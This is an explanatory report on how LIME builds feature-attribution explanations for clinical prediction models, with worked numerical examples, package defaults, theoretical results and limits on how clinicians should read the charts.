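# LIME explanations in clinical decision support: what a feature attribution can and cannot tell a clinician or patient

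## Clinical predictions and the question LIME tries to answer

Clinical decision support software gives a clinician or patient a prediction or recommendation about one person, such as the chance that a man has heart disease or that a woman in intensive care will die within 28 days. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, and many of the models are black boxes, meaning that users can see the inputs and outputs but not how the model gets from one to the other. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of such a model. It returns a short list of features of the case, such as symptoms or test results, with a number showing how strongly each counted for or against the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and medical researchers still use it ten years later.

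### From a patient's record to a probability

A prediction model starts from a table of past patients. *An explainable artificial intelligence framework for ischemic heart disease prediction* (Cenitta, Arul and colleagues, 2026) uses a public table of 303 patients from the Cleveland Clinic Foundation. Each row holds 13 items, including age, type of chest pain, cholesterol and maximum heart rate, plus a final column that records whether the patient had heart disease. Cenitta and colleagues used this table to train a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree is a branching series of questions about the patient, such as whether the maximum heart rate is above a certain value. The training program picks the questions that best separate the sick from the healthy in the table. A new patient is run through all 100 trees, and if 83 of them end at "disease",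 the output is a probability of about 83%. Every question in the forest is recorded, but nobody can usefully read 100 trees at once, so in practice the forest is a black box.

Models for scans and photographs make the same kind of prediction from pixels. Most are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable settings. Developers supply labelled images, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the settings to bring the output closer to the label. For a new patient, the model again produces a number between 0 and 1. Both kinds of model contain only the regularities in the training data that helped to predict the label, not a description of the disease.

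Developers test a model on patients held back from training and count how many it predicts correctly. Cenitta and colleagues held back 20%, about 61 people, so each patient accounts for 1.6 percentage points of accuracy in that test. They also used cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. They report an accuracy of 96.4% in their results and 98.4% in their abstract.

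The bigger problem with held-out accuracy is that the held-out patients come from the same table as the rest, so any quirk of the table is in both parts. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome, which can happen if, for instance, most of the sick patients come from one clinic with its own block of numbers. A model that picks up on the ID will do very well on the held-out patients but badly at the next hospital. In their own worked example, they trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's list for the classifier contained words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word is a spurious proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training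 data for a reason that will not hold, or should not count, when people use the model.

Quirks like these are one reason models can lose accuracy at new hospitals, along with differences in patients and treatment habits. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for adults with sepsis in intensive care. Only 27 reported a test on outside data, and three reported any prospective evaluation. The usual measure in these studies is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5. One model for sepsis with acute respiratory failure scored 0.812 on its training data and 0.714 on an outside database. Some of that drop is expected, since a model nearly always does well on the data it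 was fitted to. The result for sepsis with liver injury is more worrying, because the scores of 0.880 and 0.697 both came from outside databases.

### What appears on the screen

Clinicians often see only the prediction. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, covered 20 studies, none of which used LIME. Fifteen did not mention explanations, and in three only the developers used them. In the remaining two, radiologists saw heat maps and health workers saw boxes drawn on the image with confidence scores.

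A LIME display adds a bar chart to the probability. The display in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) shows the predicted probability beside the most influential features, with the patient's value for each, so the reader can tell whether a bar refers to a high or low reading. In Cenitta and colleagues' chart for one heart patient, a green bar shows that the number of major vessels visible on fluoroscopy (one, in this patient) counts towards "disease", and a smaller red bar shows that a normal result on another test counts against it.

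The first figure of the 2016 LIME paper gives a simple example. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists three items from the patient's record: sneezing and headache count for the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it. LIME produces this list by running the model on many altered copies of the record and fitting a simple formula to the outputs. A doctor then uses medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the prediction. Sneezing and headache are reasonable grounds for suspecting flu, but if the patient's ID number headed the list, the doctor would have reason to reject the prediction.

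The figure is an illustration, not the result of an experiment with doctors. Ribeiro and colleagues write that a doctor is clearly "much better positioned to make a decision" with such a list. They ran experiments with people in the same paper, but not with doctors judging patients, so their claim about doctors was a conjecture.

A list like this is a feature attribution, a set of numbers that measure how much each input contributed to one prediction according to a stated method. Different methods can give different numbers for the same prediction. The best-known alternative to LIME is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. For images, the usual attribution is a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the prediction; Grad-CAM is a common way to make one. A counterfactual explanation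 instead describes a change to the case that would have changed the prediction, for example that the same patient without the headache would have been classified as "no flu".

In a companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, LIME's inventors Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out that users need different kinds of explanation. Some want only the evidence for a prediction, while someone debugging a model may need the evidence against it, and others want to know what would happen if a feature had a different value. They argue for treating the model as a black box largely on practical grounds. An explainer that needs only inputs and outputs works with any model, and a hospital could replace the model without retraining its staff to read a new kind of explanation. They also concede that a black box may be unacceptable where the law or ethics requires an exact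 explanation.

### Trusting a prediction, trusting a model

The 2016 paper distinguishes trusting a prediction, which means believing it enough to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably in use. A clinician with a patient mostly has to decide whether to trust the prediction, while the hospital that buys the software has to decide whether to trust the model. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a single LIME list for the first decision and a selection of representative cases, each with its own list, for the second. Someone who reads a few dozen lists and keeps finding the ID number learns something about the model that a single list might not show. Clinicians who use the software one patient at a time don't normally see the lists together.

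More trust is also not always better. A clinician who trusts a wrong prediction is worse off than one who ignores it, and following a model's wrong advice is called over-reliance. In the inventors' own account, the doctor may use the list to reject a prediction as well as to accept it. An explanation that made doctors more confident in every prediction, right or wrong, would fail that purpose even if the doctors liked it.

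### Three questions that are easy to confuse

According to the tutorial *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), LIME addresses the question of why this patient received this prediction. That wording is accurate, but it sits very close to "why is this patient ill?", and closer still to "is the patient really ill?" A clinician holding the flu list could have any of these in mind:

- What did the model respond to?
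- Is its prediction right for this patient?
- What is causing the patient's condition?

LIME was designed to show what the model responded to. Mathematics and testing are needed to establish whether it does so reliably, but people can misread an explanation either way. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who reads a SHAP value for age in a prediction of chronic heart disease. The doctor may assume that patients of similar age would have similar values. If a plot of many patients shows the values rising with age, the doctor may also assume that increasing a patient's age in the model would raise the predicted risk. Neither assumption is necessarily true. The example concerns SHAP, but it is just as tempting to read a general rule into one patient's number on a LIME chart.

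The list is only indirect evidence of whether the prediction is right for the patient. The doctor in the figure infers that the prediction is more likely to be correct if the model's reasons are medically sensible. That inference is fair, but it can fail in both directions. A patient with hay fever may sneeze and have a headache, so a list citing those symptoms would look sensible even though the diagnosis is wrong. The newsgroup classifier labeled 94% of the held-out posts correctly despite its absurd reliance on the word "Posting". To judge the prediction, a clinician also needs to know how the model performs on similar patients and whether the record leaves out something important.

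A feature can help predict an illness without causing it, so an attribution does not identify the cause. This is obvious for a symptom, such as sneezing in flu, but easy to miss when the features are risk factors. *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts*, a 2025 article on statistics and machine learning in health prediction, gives the example of the KFRE, a formula for the risk of kidney failure. One of its inputs is the albumin-creatinine ratio, a urine measurement. Entering a lower ratio reduces the predicted risk, but the article warns that the new figure is probably not the risk the patient would have after treatment to lower the ratio. Anyone can read the KFRE formula, so the problem does not depend on the model being a black box. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, a 2026 review, warns that surgeons may misread attributions in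 the same way, by taking a feature that merely accompanies infection and cannot be modified for a target of treatment.

### LIME in clinical papers today

Researchers still recommend LIME and apply it to clinical predictions. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026) tells developers to interpret their model with SHAP, LIME or similar tools. *Stage-specific cancer survival prediction enriched by explainable machine learning* (2026) uses LIME for the patients with the lowest predicted chance of survival, and warns that misreading the output could harm patients. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), a study with cardiovascular health professionals, names SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM as the methods healthcare researchers apply most, and attributes this to popularity rather than systematic comparison.

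Usually, though, far fewer studies use LIME than SHAP. Of the 75 sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed, 64 reported some explanation method; SHAP was the most frequent, then rankings of feature importance, then LIME. A 2026 review, *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, found 21 studies with SHAP and one with LIME. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found LIME in one of 61 studies that reported an explanation method. LIME is among the three most common methods in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, but only 40 of the 213 studies there used any method at all. LIME is therefore "widely used" in the sense that it appears in nearly every branch of clinical machine learning, but it is seldom the main tool. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* suggests that part of the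 reason may be LIME's instability, its tendency to give different lists for the same patient on different runs.

Papers that use LIME often say that it builds trust. Cenitta and colleagues write that their heart-disease charts build trust with clinicians. Their abstract mentions domain experts who assess the explanations, but the results report no such assessment, and the paper lists evaluation with clinicians as future work. Sun (2026), in *Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers*, writes that a LIME chart for one patient fosters trust, but acknowledges that no clinician assessed the explanations and that nobody measured their fidelity or stability. *Explainable AI for Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction Using Simulated Federated Learning* (2026) also links LIME to public trust, but describes it as a game-theoretic method that shares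 out the prediction additively. That description fits SHAP rather than LIME, whose weights do not in general add up to the prediction.

Papers on explainable AI rarely test their claims of explainability with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainable AI across all fields. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The search will have missed studies that describe their participants in other words, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would only bring the share to 7%. Many of the 128 evaluations were also weak. Some had two or three experts as participants, and some only asked people whether they found the method explainable.

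*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a 2026 user study, tested attributions, counterfactuals and rules as explanations for a model that predicts clinical deterioration. All three raised clinicians' reported trust in the model. Higher reported trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, since a clinician can also report more trust in a wrong prediction.

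## How LIME builds an explanation, step by step

Each bar on a LIME chart shows a coefficient of the simple formula that LIME fits to the model's outputs on altered copies of the case. This formula is a surrogate model, which is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. It is called local because it only has to imitate the model for cases close to the one on the screen. Ribeiro and colleagues settled for a local surrogate because a formula short enough to read can rarely match a complicated model everywhere, but may match it well enough for similar cases.

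A hypothetical patient comes to an emergency department with a fever, low blood oxygen and a history of asthma, and a model estimates her risk of deteriorating at 45%.

### Altered copies of the patient

LIME first divides the case into interpretable components, which are units that a person can understand and the software can switch off. This patient's three components are the fever, the low oxygen and the asthma. In a document the components are words, and in an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The model itself may use different inputs. Many text models, for example, turn each word into a long row of numbers that would mean nothing to a doctor, so LIME reports on the words instead.

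Ribeiro and colleagues write x for the case in the form the model takes as input, and x′ for a row of ones and zeros with one place for each component of the case. The patient's x′ is (1, 1, 1).

A perturbed sample, written z′, is a copy of that row with some of the ones changed to zeros. LIME randomly picks how many components to keep, and then which ones. The row (1, 0, 1), for example, is the same patient with the fever and the asthma but normal oxygen. The model can't take a row of three digits as input, so LIME rebuilds the full record z that the row describes, runs the model on it and stores the output f(z). This is the only way LIME uses the model. If the model gives probabilities for several diagnoses, LIME explains each probability separately.

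Three components allow eight combinations. Thirteen allow 8,192, and an image cut into 50 patches allows more than a million billion, so LIME draws a random sample of them, typically 5,000. The running time depends on the number of samples and how long the model takes to process each one, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

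LIME's lists can vary from one run to the next because this selection is random. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because close copies count for more than distant ones. That reasoning seems doubtful, since giving distant copies less weight leaves fewer to average over. Developers can fix the random draw so that every run gives the same list, but that doesn't make the list more accurate.

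### Weights, loss and the limit on length

Each perturbed sample gets a weight according to how closely it resembles the patient:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the patient and the altered copy, which can be measured in several ways. σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. An exact copy has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ has 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has 0.02. Because σ defines what counts as "near the patient", changing it can change the explanation.

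LIME then looks for the formula that solves this problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

- f is the black-box model and x is the case.
- G is the family of formulas that LIME may choose from, and g is one candidate. Ribeiro and colleagues allow for decision trees or lists of rules, but they use only linear formulas, which add up one number for each component that is switched on.
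- L is the loss, a measure of how badly g imitates f near the case, as defined by the weights πₓ.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.
- "argmin" means the g that makes the total in brackets as small as possible. That g is the explanation, ξ(x).

The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

For every perturbed sample, LIME squares the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's, multiplies it by the sample's weight and adds the result to the total. Squaring makes large gaps count disproportionately, so one gap of 0.2 adds as much to the total as four gaps of 0.1 in samples of equal weight.

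The penalty Ω could rise gradually as the formula gets longer, but in practice it is a hard limit: zero if the formula has at most K components and infinite if it has more. The formula therefore can't exceed K components, even if another would greatly improve the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they kept it constant and left choosing the right value to later work.

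Finding the best K components exactly is impractical. Choosing ten words out of 100 would mean comparing about 17 trillion sets. The paper takes a shortcut through the Lasso, a form of linear regression that charges a price for the total size of the coefficients and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. At a high enough price every coefficient is zero. As the price falls, components enter the formula, and LIME uses the path they trace to select K of them. It then throws away the Lasso's coefficients, which the price has made too small, and fits the K survivors again by ordinary weighted least squares. These final coefficients are the weights on the chart. (LIME therefore has two kinds of weight, one for each perturbed sample and one for each component. The rest of this section calls the first kind "sample weights".)

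The software differs from the paper in several places. By default, the LIME source code builds a list of up to six components by adding one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit. For a longer list, it fits all the components together and keeps those with the largest weights. The Lasso is optional. The last step is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild pull towards zero, and it includes an intercept, a constant that the paper's formula lacks. The code for text and images also takes the square root of the sample weight defined above, which has the same effect as making σ about 1.4 times larger, so two papers that report the same kernel width may have used different neighbourhoods.

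### A worked case

Suppose that the model behind the patient's 45% is this:

Risk = 0.10 + 0.20 × fever + 0.30 × low oxygen − 0.15 × (low oxygen × asthma)

Each finding counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so the last term applies only to patients who have both low oxygen and asthma. Lowering the risk for asthma looks medically wrong, but a real pneumonia model learned something similar. LIME has no access to the formula, which is shown here so that readers can compare the explanation with how the model actually calculates risk.

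With only three components, random sampling is unnecessary, so the table uses each of the eight combinations once. Each finding switched off divides the sample weight by three, which follows from the paper's formula if D² is the number of findings switched off and σ is about 0.95. The last column shows the output of LIME's final surrogate.

| Fever | Low oxygen | Asthma | Model's risk | Sample weight | Surrogate's risk |
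|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 0.45 | 1 | 0.459 |
| off | on | on | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.259 |
| on | off | on | 0.30 | 1/3 | 0.272 |
| on | on | off | 0.60 | 1/3 | 0.572 |
| on | off | off | 0.30 | 1/9 | 0.384 |
| off | on | off | 0.40 | 1/9 | 0.372 |
| off | off | on | 0.10 | 1/9 | 0.072 |
| off | off | off | 0.10 | 1/27 | 0.184 |

Weighted least squares gives this surrogate:

Risk ≈ 0.184 + 0.20 × fever + 0.1875 × low oxygen − 0.1125 × asthma

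The table is balanced enough that a reader can check each weight by hand. In the four rows with asthma on, the weighted average of the model's risk is 0.3625. In the four rows with asthma off it is 0.475. The difference is −0.1125, the weight for asthma. The same sum works for the other two findings. (The software's ridge step would spoil the example, because with only eight samples the pull towards zero would shrink every weight by more than two thirds. With thousands of samples it hardly matters.)

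The fever weight of +0.20 is exactly right. Fever has its own term in the model, so switching it off lowers the risk by 0.20 whatever else the patient has. But the weight describes the model's arithmetic. It doesn't mean that fever is making the patient worse, or that paracetamol would make her safer.

LIME's weight for low oxygen is harder to interpret because the effect of low oxygen in the model depends on whether the patient has asthma. It adds 0.30 to the predicted risk for a patient without asthma and 0.15 for a patient with asthma. LIME's weight of +0.1875 is a weighted average of the two and isn't the true effect for any patient. This patient has asthma, so changing her recorded oxygen level to normal would lower the model's predicted risk by 0.15.

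Asthma has the same problem. It lowers the predicted risk by 0.15 when oxygen is low and does nothing otherwise. Rows with low oxygen carry three quarters of the total sample weight, so asthma's bar is three quarters of −0.15, or −0.1125. A clinician who sees this bar learns correctly that asthma lowered the prediction, which is worth questioning. The bar doesn't show that the effect depends on low oxygen, and it isn't evidence that asthma protects anybody.

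The intercept of 0.184 is the surrogate's risk for a patient with none of the three findings. The model's own figure is 0.10.

LIME's weights differ from the effects of switching off each finding by itself, which are 0.20 for fever, 0.15 for low oxygen and −0.15 for asthma. With an intercept of 0.25, a surrogate with those weights would match the model exactly in six of the eight rows, including this patient's own, but would be wrong by 0.15 in the two rows where both low oxygen and asthma are off. Because the loss squares the errors, those two misses produce a larger loss (0.0033) than the small errors that LIME's surrogate spreads over all eight rows (0.0019). LIME's surrogate is therefore slightly wrong for the patient herself, giving 0.459 instead of 0.45, because this fit avoids a bigger error for people less like her.

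The limit K can matter more than any of this. With K = 2, the selection step would keep fever and low oxygen but drop asthma, the one feature that should worry a clinician. The chart would then give no sign that the model had used asthma.

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the model near the case. Its standard measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, which is 0.95 here. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user an estimate of local fidelity. The package computes R² for each explanation, but its standard display shows only the predicted probability, the bars and the feature values, so a clinician can't tell from it whether the surrogate fits well.

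According to the package's README, the weights should be read as changes in probability. Its example is a newsgroup post that a classifier assigns to "atheism" with probability 0.58. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.11 towards that class, so without them the probability should be about 0.58 − 0.14 − 0.11 = 0.33 (the README incorrectly gives 0.31). By the same method, switching off both low oxygen and asthma should lower the patient's probability from 0.45 to 0.375, but the model's actual output is 0.30. To find out what the model would do without a finding, it is safer to remove the finding and run the model again.

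### Text, images and tables

The patient's findings were easy to switch off because each was either present or absent. Other kinds of data need a decision about what "off" means. The table below gives the defaults, taken from the LIME package documentation and, for images, from the code. These defaults seem stable, since Ecosyste.ms' *Lime*, a listing of the project last synced in May 2025, dates the latest code change to July 2024.

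| Setting | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | a word, with all its occurrences | a patch of similar pixels | a column, with numbers cut into quartiles |
| "Off" | delete the word | fill the patch with its average colour | redraw the value, and get a different quartile or category |
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine, times 100 | cosine | Euclidean |
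| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Maximum length of list | 10 | no practical limit; 5 patches shown | 10 |

The repository's introduction illustrates LIME on text with the sentence "I hate this movie". LIME runs the classifier on fragments such as "I hate movie" and "I this movie". If the output changes mainly when "hate" is missing, "hate" gets the largest weight. The fragments aren't normal English, and in a clinical note the deletions can change the facts. Deleting "no" from "no fever", for example, produces a note about a patient with a fever. The weight for "no" then depends partly on how the model classifies patients with a fever, which few readers of the chart would guess.

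For images, LIME greys out the patches that are off in the paper's version. The current code fills each of these patches with its own average colour by default, though a developer can choose a fixed colour instead. Averaging removes texture and detail but keeps overall brightness, so an evenly white patch of a chest X-ray stays white when it is "off". Even if the model had relied on that whiteness, hiding the patch would barely change the output, and the patch would get a weight near zero.

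The image code also departs from the paper by hiding each patch independently, with a 50% chance. For an image of 50 patches, nearly every sample therefore has between 15 and 35 hidden, and a sample with only one or two hidden practically never occurs. In practice, a sample "near the case" is a scan with about half of its area blurred out, rather than the close copy most people would picture.

Most of the clinical models in this report's first section work on tables, where switching a feature off makes the least sense because a patient's age, for example, can't be removed. The table version of LIME therefore redraws the value in each column and checks whether the new value falls in the same group as the patient's. By default, it divides each numerical column into quartiles, four groups that each hold a quarter of the training patients. The component is 1 if the redrawn value is in the patient's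 quartile and 0 otherwise.

A bar for age in such a chart has a label like "62 < age ≤ 70". Its weight compares patients in that range with everyone younger or older. A positive weight doesn't mean that risk rises with age, since the model might predict a lower risk for people over 70. The weight also doesn't distinguish a patient of 63 from one of 70. However, quartiles can handle a feature such as potassium, where both low and high values are dangerous. A normal reading gets a negative weight, whereas a straight line fitted to the raw values might be nearly flat. The repository's list of planned work describes grouping as "definitely more interpretable", but includes finding better alternatives and better ways of sampling around a case.

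The sampling may be the bigger weakness. According to the documentation, LIME draws numerical values from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the training data, and draws categories as often as they occur there. The samples therefore centre on the average patient. LIME can centre the numerical draws on the patient in question, but does not do so by default. It relies on the sample weights to make the explanation local. SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter in an online teaching book, describes sampling close to the case instead, and cites a 2018 paper by Laugel and colleagues that argues for this.

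The default sample weights are not very selective either, so an explanation built with them is only loosely local when every column is a quartile or a category. In that case, the distance depends only on how many columns differ from the patient's. Because the kernel width grows with the number of columns, a perturbed sample that differs from the patient in every column keeps the same share of the full weight however many columns there are. That share is 17% by the paper's formula. The text and image code takes the square root, which raises the share to 41%.

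LIME also redraws each column separately, so a perturbed sample can have a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic, or describe a 20-year-old who has smoked for 30 years. The model's training data included no such patients, so its output for them can be almost anything, but the surrogate must still fit that output. Despite these complications, researchers in LIME's early years concentrated on images and rarely evaluated it on tables, as Dieber and Kirrane (2020) found in *Why model why?*.

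Other programs that offer LIME have different defaults. The R version, according to its manual from the R Project, measures distance by Gower's method, which is designed for data that mixes numbers and categories. KDD Lab's *Source code for xailib.explainers.lime_explainer* passes data to the original package but doesn't group values into quartiles unless the user asks for it. DEEL's documentation gives defaults of 150 perturbed samples and a kernel width of 45, with a warning that the width must suit the size of the input, or all the similarities will be close to zero. A medical paper that says only that it "used LIME" leaves out much of what a reader would need to reproduce its charts.

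### Choosing cases to represent the whole model

Ribeiro and colleagues use a procedure called submodular pick to choose representative cases for judging a whole model. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read.

The procedure first explains many cases and puts the results in a grid, with a row for each case and a column for each component. Each cell holds the size of the component's weight in that case, ignoring whether it counted for or against the prediction. A component's importance is the square root of its column total, so components that appear in many explanations score highly. The coverage of a set of cases is the sum of the importance scores of all components that appear in at least one of them. Each component counts only once, however many of the chosen cases contain it, so the procedure tends to avoid near-duplicates.

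Take four patients and, for simplicity, give every listed component a weight of 1:

| Patient | Components in the explanation |
|---|---|
| A | fever, cough |
| B | fever, cough, low oxygen |
| C | fever, low oxygen |
| D | clinic code, age |

Fever appears three times and has an importance of √3, or 1.73. Cough and low oxygen have 1.41 each, and clinic code and age have 1 each. Patient B comes first because it has the highest coverage, 4.56. Patients A and C would then add nothing, because B's explanation already contains all of their components. Patient D adds 2, so it comes second. A reader with time for two explanations sees B and D, and learns that the model uses the clinic code. If the two patients were picked at random, the reader would have an even chance of missing this.

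Finding the best set is impractical when there are many cases, so the procedure works greedily, as in the example, by adding whichever case raises coverage most at each step. Coverage is "submodular", meaning that a case never adds more to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller one. For such problems, greedy selection always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. By default, the package explains 1,000 randomly chosen cases and returns five.

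The guarantee concerns coverage of the components in LIME's lists and doesn't ensure that the selected cases reveal what is wrong with the model. A component that matters in only a handful of patients has low importance, so a selection of five cases may miss it. If the individual lists are misleading, a well-chosen selection of them will be too. The method also needs components that mean the same thing in every case. Fever meets this requirement, but the seventh patch of one scan has nothing to do with the seventh patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by features such as their colours, but leave the problem of images for future work. The paper therefore offers no finished way to choose representative cases in radiology.

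### Limits that the inventors stated

Ribeiro and colleagues name two situations in which LIME can fail even if everything runs as designed. In one, the model is so nonlinear, even close to the case, that no short linear formula can approximate it. The asthma term in the worked case was a mild example. In a severe example, two drugs are safe together, and the model predicts a risk of 0.50 for patients who take exactly one of them and 0.10 for everyone else. For a patient on both drugs, with sample weights as in the worked case, LIME would give each drug a weight of −0.20. The surrogate would then predict a risk of 0.55 for a patient on neither drug, while the model predicts 0.10. The chart would look normal, but the fit would be poor, with an R² of only 0.40, and a reader who could see that figure would have some warning.

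The other situation arises when the interpretable components can't express the model's reason. The paper's example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The sepia tone belongs to the whole picture, so no list of patches can convey it. The documentation for ELI5, another package with a LIME-style text explainer, describes a similar case in which a classifier responds to a word at the start of a document but not at the end. A surrogate that only registers whether the word is present may not be able to imitate that classifier. In medicine, the equivalent might be a model that reacts to the overall contrast of an X-ray, which can differ between scanners.

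LIME's linear formula can fit the model's output well and still produce a misleading chart. If LIME greys out patches of a sepia photograph, each grey patch makes the picture a little less sepia, and the probability of "retro" may fall steadily. A linear formula could match that fall closely by giving every patch a small positive weight. The chart would then highlight the few patches with slightly higher weights, perhaps a face or a window, as though the model had relied on those objects in particular.

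## What the mathematics says a LIME weight measures

A LIME weight is a difference between two averages. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out which averages for the package's default treatment of tables. Their account of the sampling is more exact than the documentation's. For each numerical column, LIME picks one of the four quartiles, each with the same chance, and then draws a value inside it from a normal curve cut off at the quartile's edges. With enough perturbed samples, their formula for a column's weight rearranges to a subtraction:

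weight = (average output for samples inside the patient's quartile) − (average output for samples outside it)

Both averages take the sample weights into account. The same subtraction gave asthma its −0.1125 in the worked case.

The proof assumes that every column is numerical, that the patient's values lie within the range of the training data, and that the model's output is bounded, as a probability always is. It leaves out the ridge step and, more importantly, the step that shortens the list of features.

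For ten columns, the proof guarantees the result only with more than 20 million billion samples, while LIME's default is 5,000. Guarantees of this kind often require far more samples than are needed in practice, and the simulations suggest that this one does. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on linear models with 10 and 20 columns, using 5,000 samples each time, and the average weights matched the formula. Individual runs still varied around the average, and a clinician normally sees the result of only one run.

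LIME weights have some reassuring properties for any bounded model. A column the model ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. The weights for an average of several models are the average of those models' weights, so a random forest's weights are the average of its trees' weights. Tiny changes to the model's outputs, such as rounding errors, change the weights only slightly.

LIME gives two patients the same list of weights, apart from noise, if they fall in the same quartile in every column. The model may give them quite different probabilities, but the weights can't explain the difference.

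### When a weight follows the model's slope

A linear model multiplies each value by a fixed slope and adds up the results. Its slopes can be read directly, so it makes a good minimum test of an explanation method. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) applied this test to a simplified LIME that draws normally distributed samples and weights them based on their actual distance from the case. They proved that each LIME weight is proportional to the model's slope for that feature.

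But the constant of proportionality can differ between columns. One of their models had ten columns but used only two, with slopes of 10 and −10. LIME correctly gave the eight unused columns weights of about zero, but it gave the other two about 11.4 and −4.1. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the −4.1 weight disappeared, although the model still relied on that column just as much.

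In the default version, the kernel width can't make a linear model's feature vanish, because it cancels out of the formula. The weight is:

slope × (mean value in the patient's quartile − average of the other three quartile means)

Suppose a model adds one percentage point of risk for each year of age, and the quartiles have mean ages of 45, 57, 66 and 78.

| Patient's age | Mean of that quartile | Average of the other means | LIME's weight for age |
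|---|---|---|---|
| 52 or under | 45 | 67 | −22 points |
| 53 to 62 | 57 | 63 | −6 points |
| 63 to 70 | 66 | 60 | +6 points |
| over 70 | 78 | 56 | +22 points |

The model's predicted risks for patients aged 62 and 63 differ by one point. But LIME gives age a weight of −6 for one and +6 for the other, because each weight compares only that patient's age group with the rest.

A poor choice of groups can also give a feature a weight of zero when the model uses it. If the developer uses five age groups with means of 42, 54, 62, 70 and 82, the middle mean equals the average of the other four. Anyone in the middle group then gets a weight of zero for age, however steep the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this effect with a ten-column linear model and a case in the middle of the data. Changing from four groups to five brought every weight close to zero. Using four groups helps because none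 is in the middle, but skewed data can still produce a weight of zero. For a blood test with quartile means of 10, 20, 30 and 60, patients in the third quartile get a weight of zero because 30 is the average of the other three means.

Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar formula for text in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) and showed that LIME gives meaningful weights for linear models and simple decision trees. Garreau and Mardaoui showed the same for images in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) when the model is linear or an elementary shape detector. They also found that, for models whose output changes smoothly, the weight of a patch resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. The integrated gradients method changes a blank or neutral image into the real one in small steps and adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel at each step.

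Both papers leave more complex models to future work. A method that failed on linear models would be hard to trust on anything else, but success on linear models is little evidence that it works on a neural network trained on chest X-rays.

### The same patient with a wider kernel

Kernel width matters again once features interact, as low oxygen and asthma do in the worked case. The table shows what happens if LIME gives the same eight combinations equal weight, which is the limit as the kernel widens.

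| Finding | Effect of switching it off alone | LIME's weight, original kernel | LIME's weight, equal sample weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Low oxygen | +0.15 | +0.1875 | +0.225 |
| Asthma | −0.15 | −0.1125 | −0.075 |

(The signs in the first column of numbers show what the finding contributes when it is present.)

The top-ranked feature changes from fever to low oxygen, and the bar for asthma shrinks by a third, although the patient and the model are the same. With equal sample weights, half of the combinations in the comparison have no asthma, so the larger effect of low oxygen in patients without asthma has more influence on its LIME weight.

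Low oxygen ranks above fever once each switched-off finding reduces a sample's weight by less than half. The package's default kernel width for three columns, about 1.3, meets this condition if LIME draws the eight combinations equally often. The change would be hard to notice from R², which is 0.95 with the original kernel and 0.94 with equal sample weights. The surrogate's risk estimate for this patient does move further from the model's 0.45, rising from 0.459 to 0.4875.

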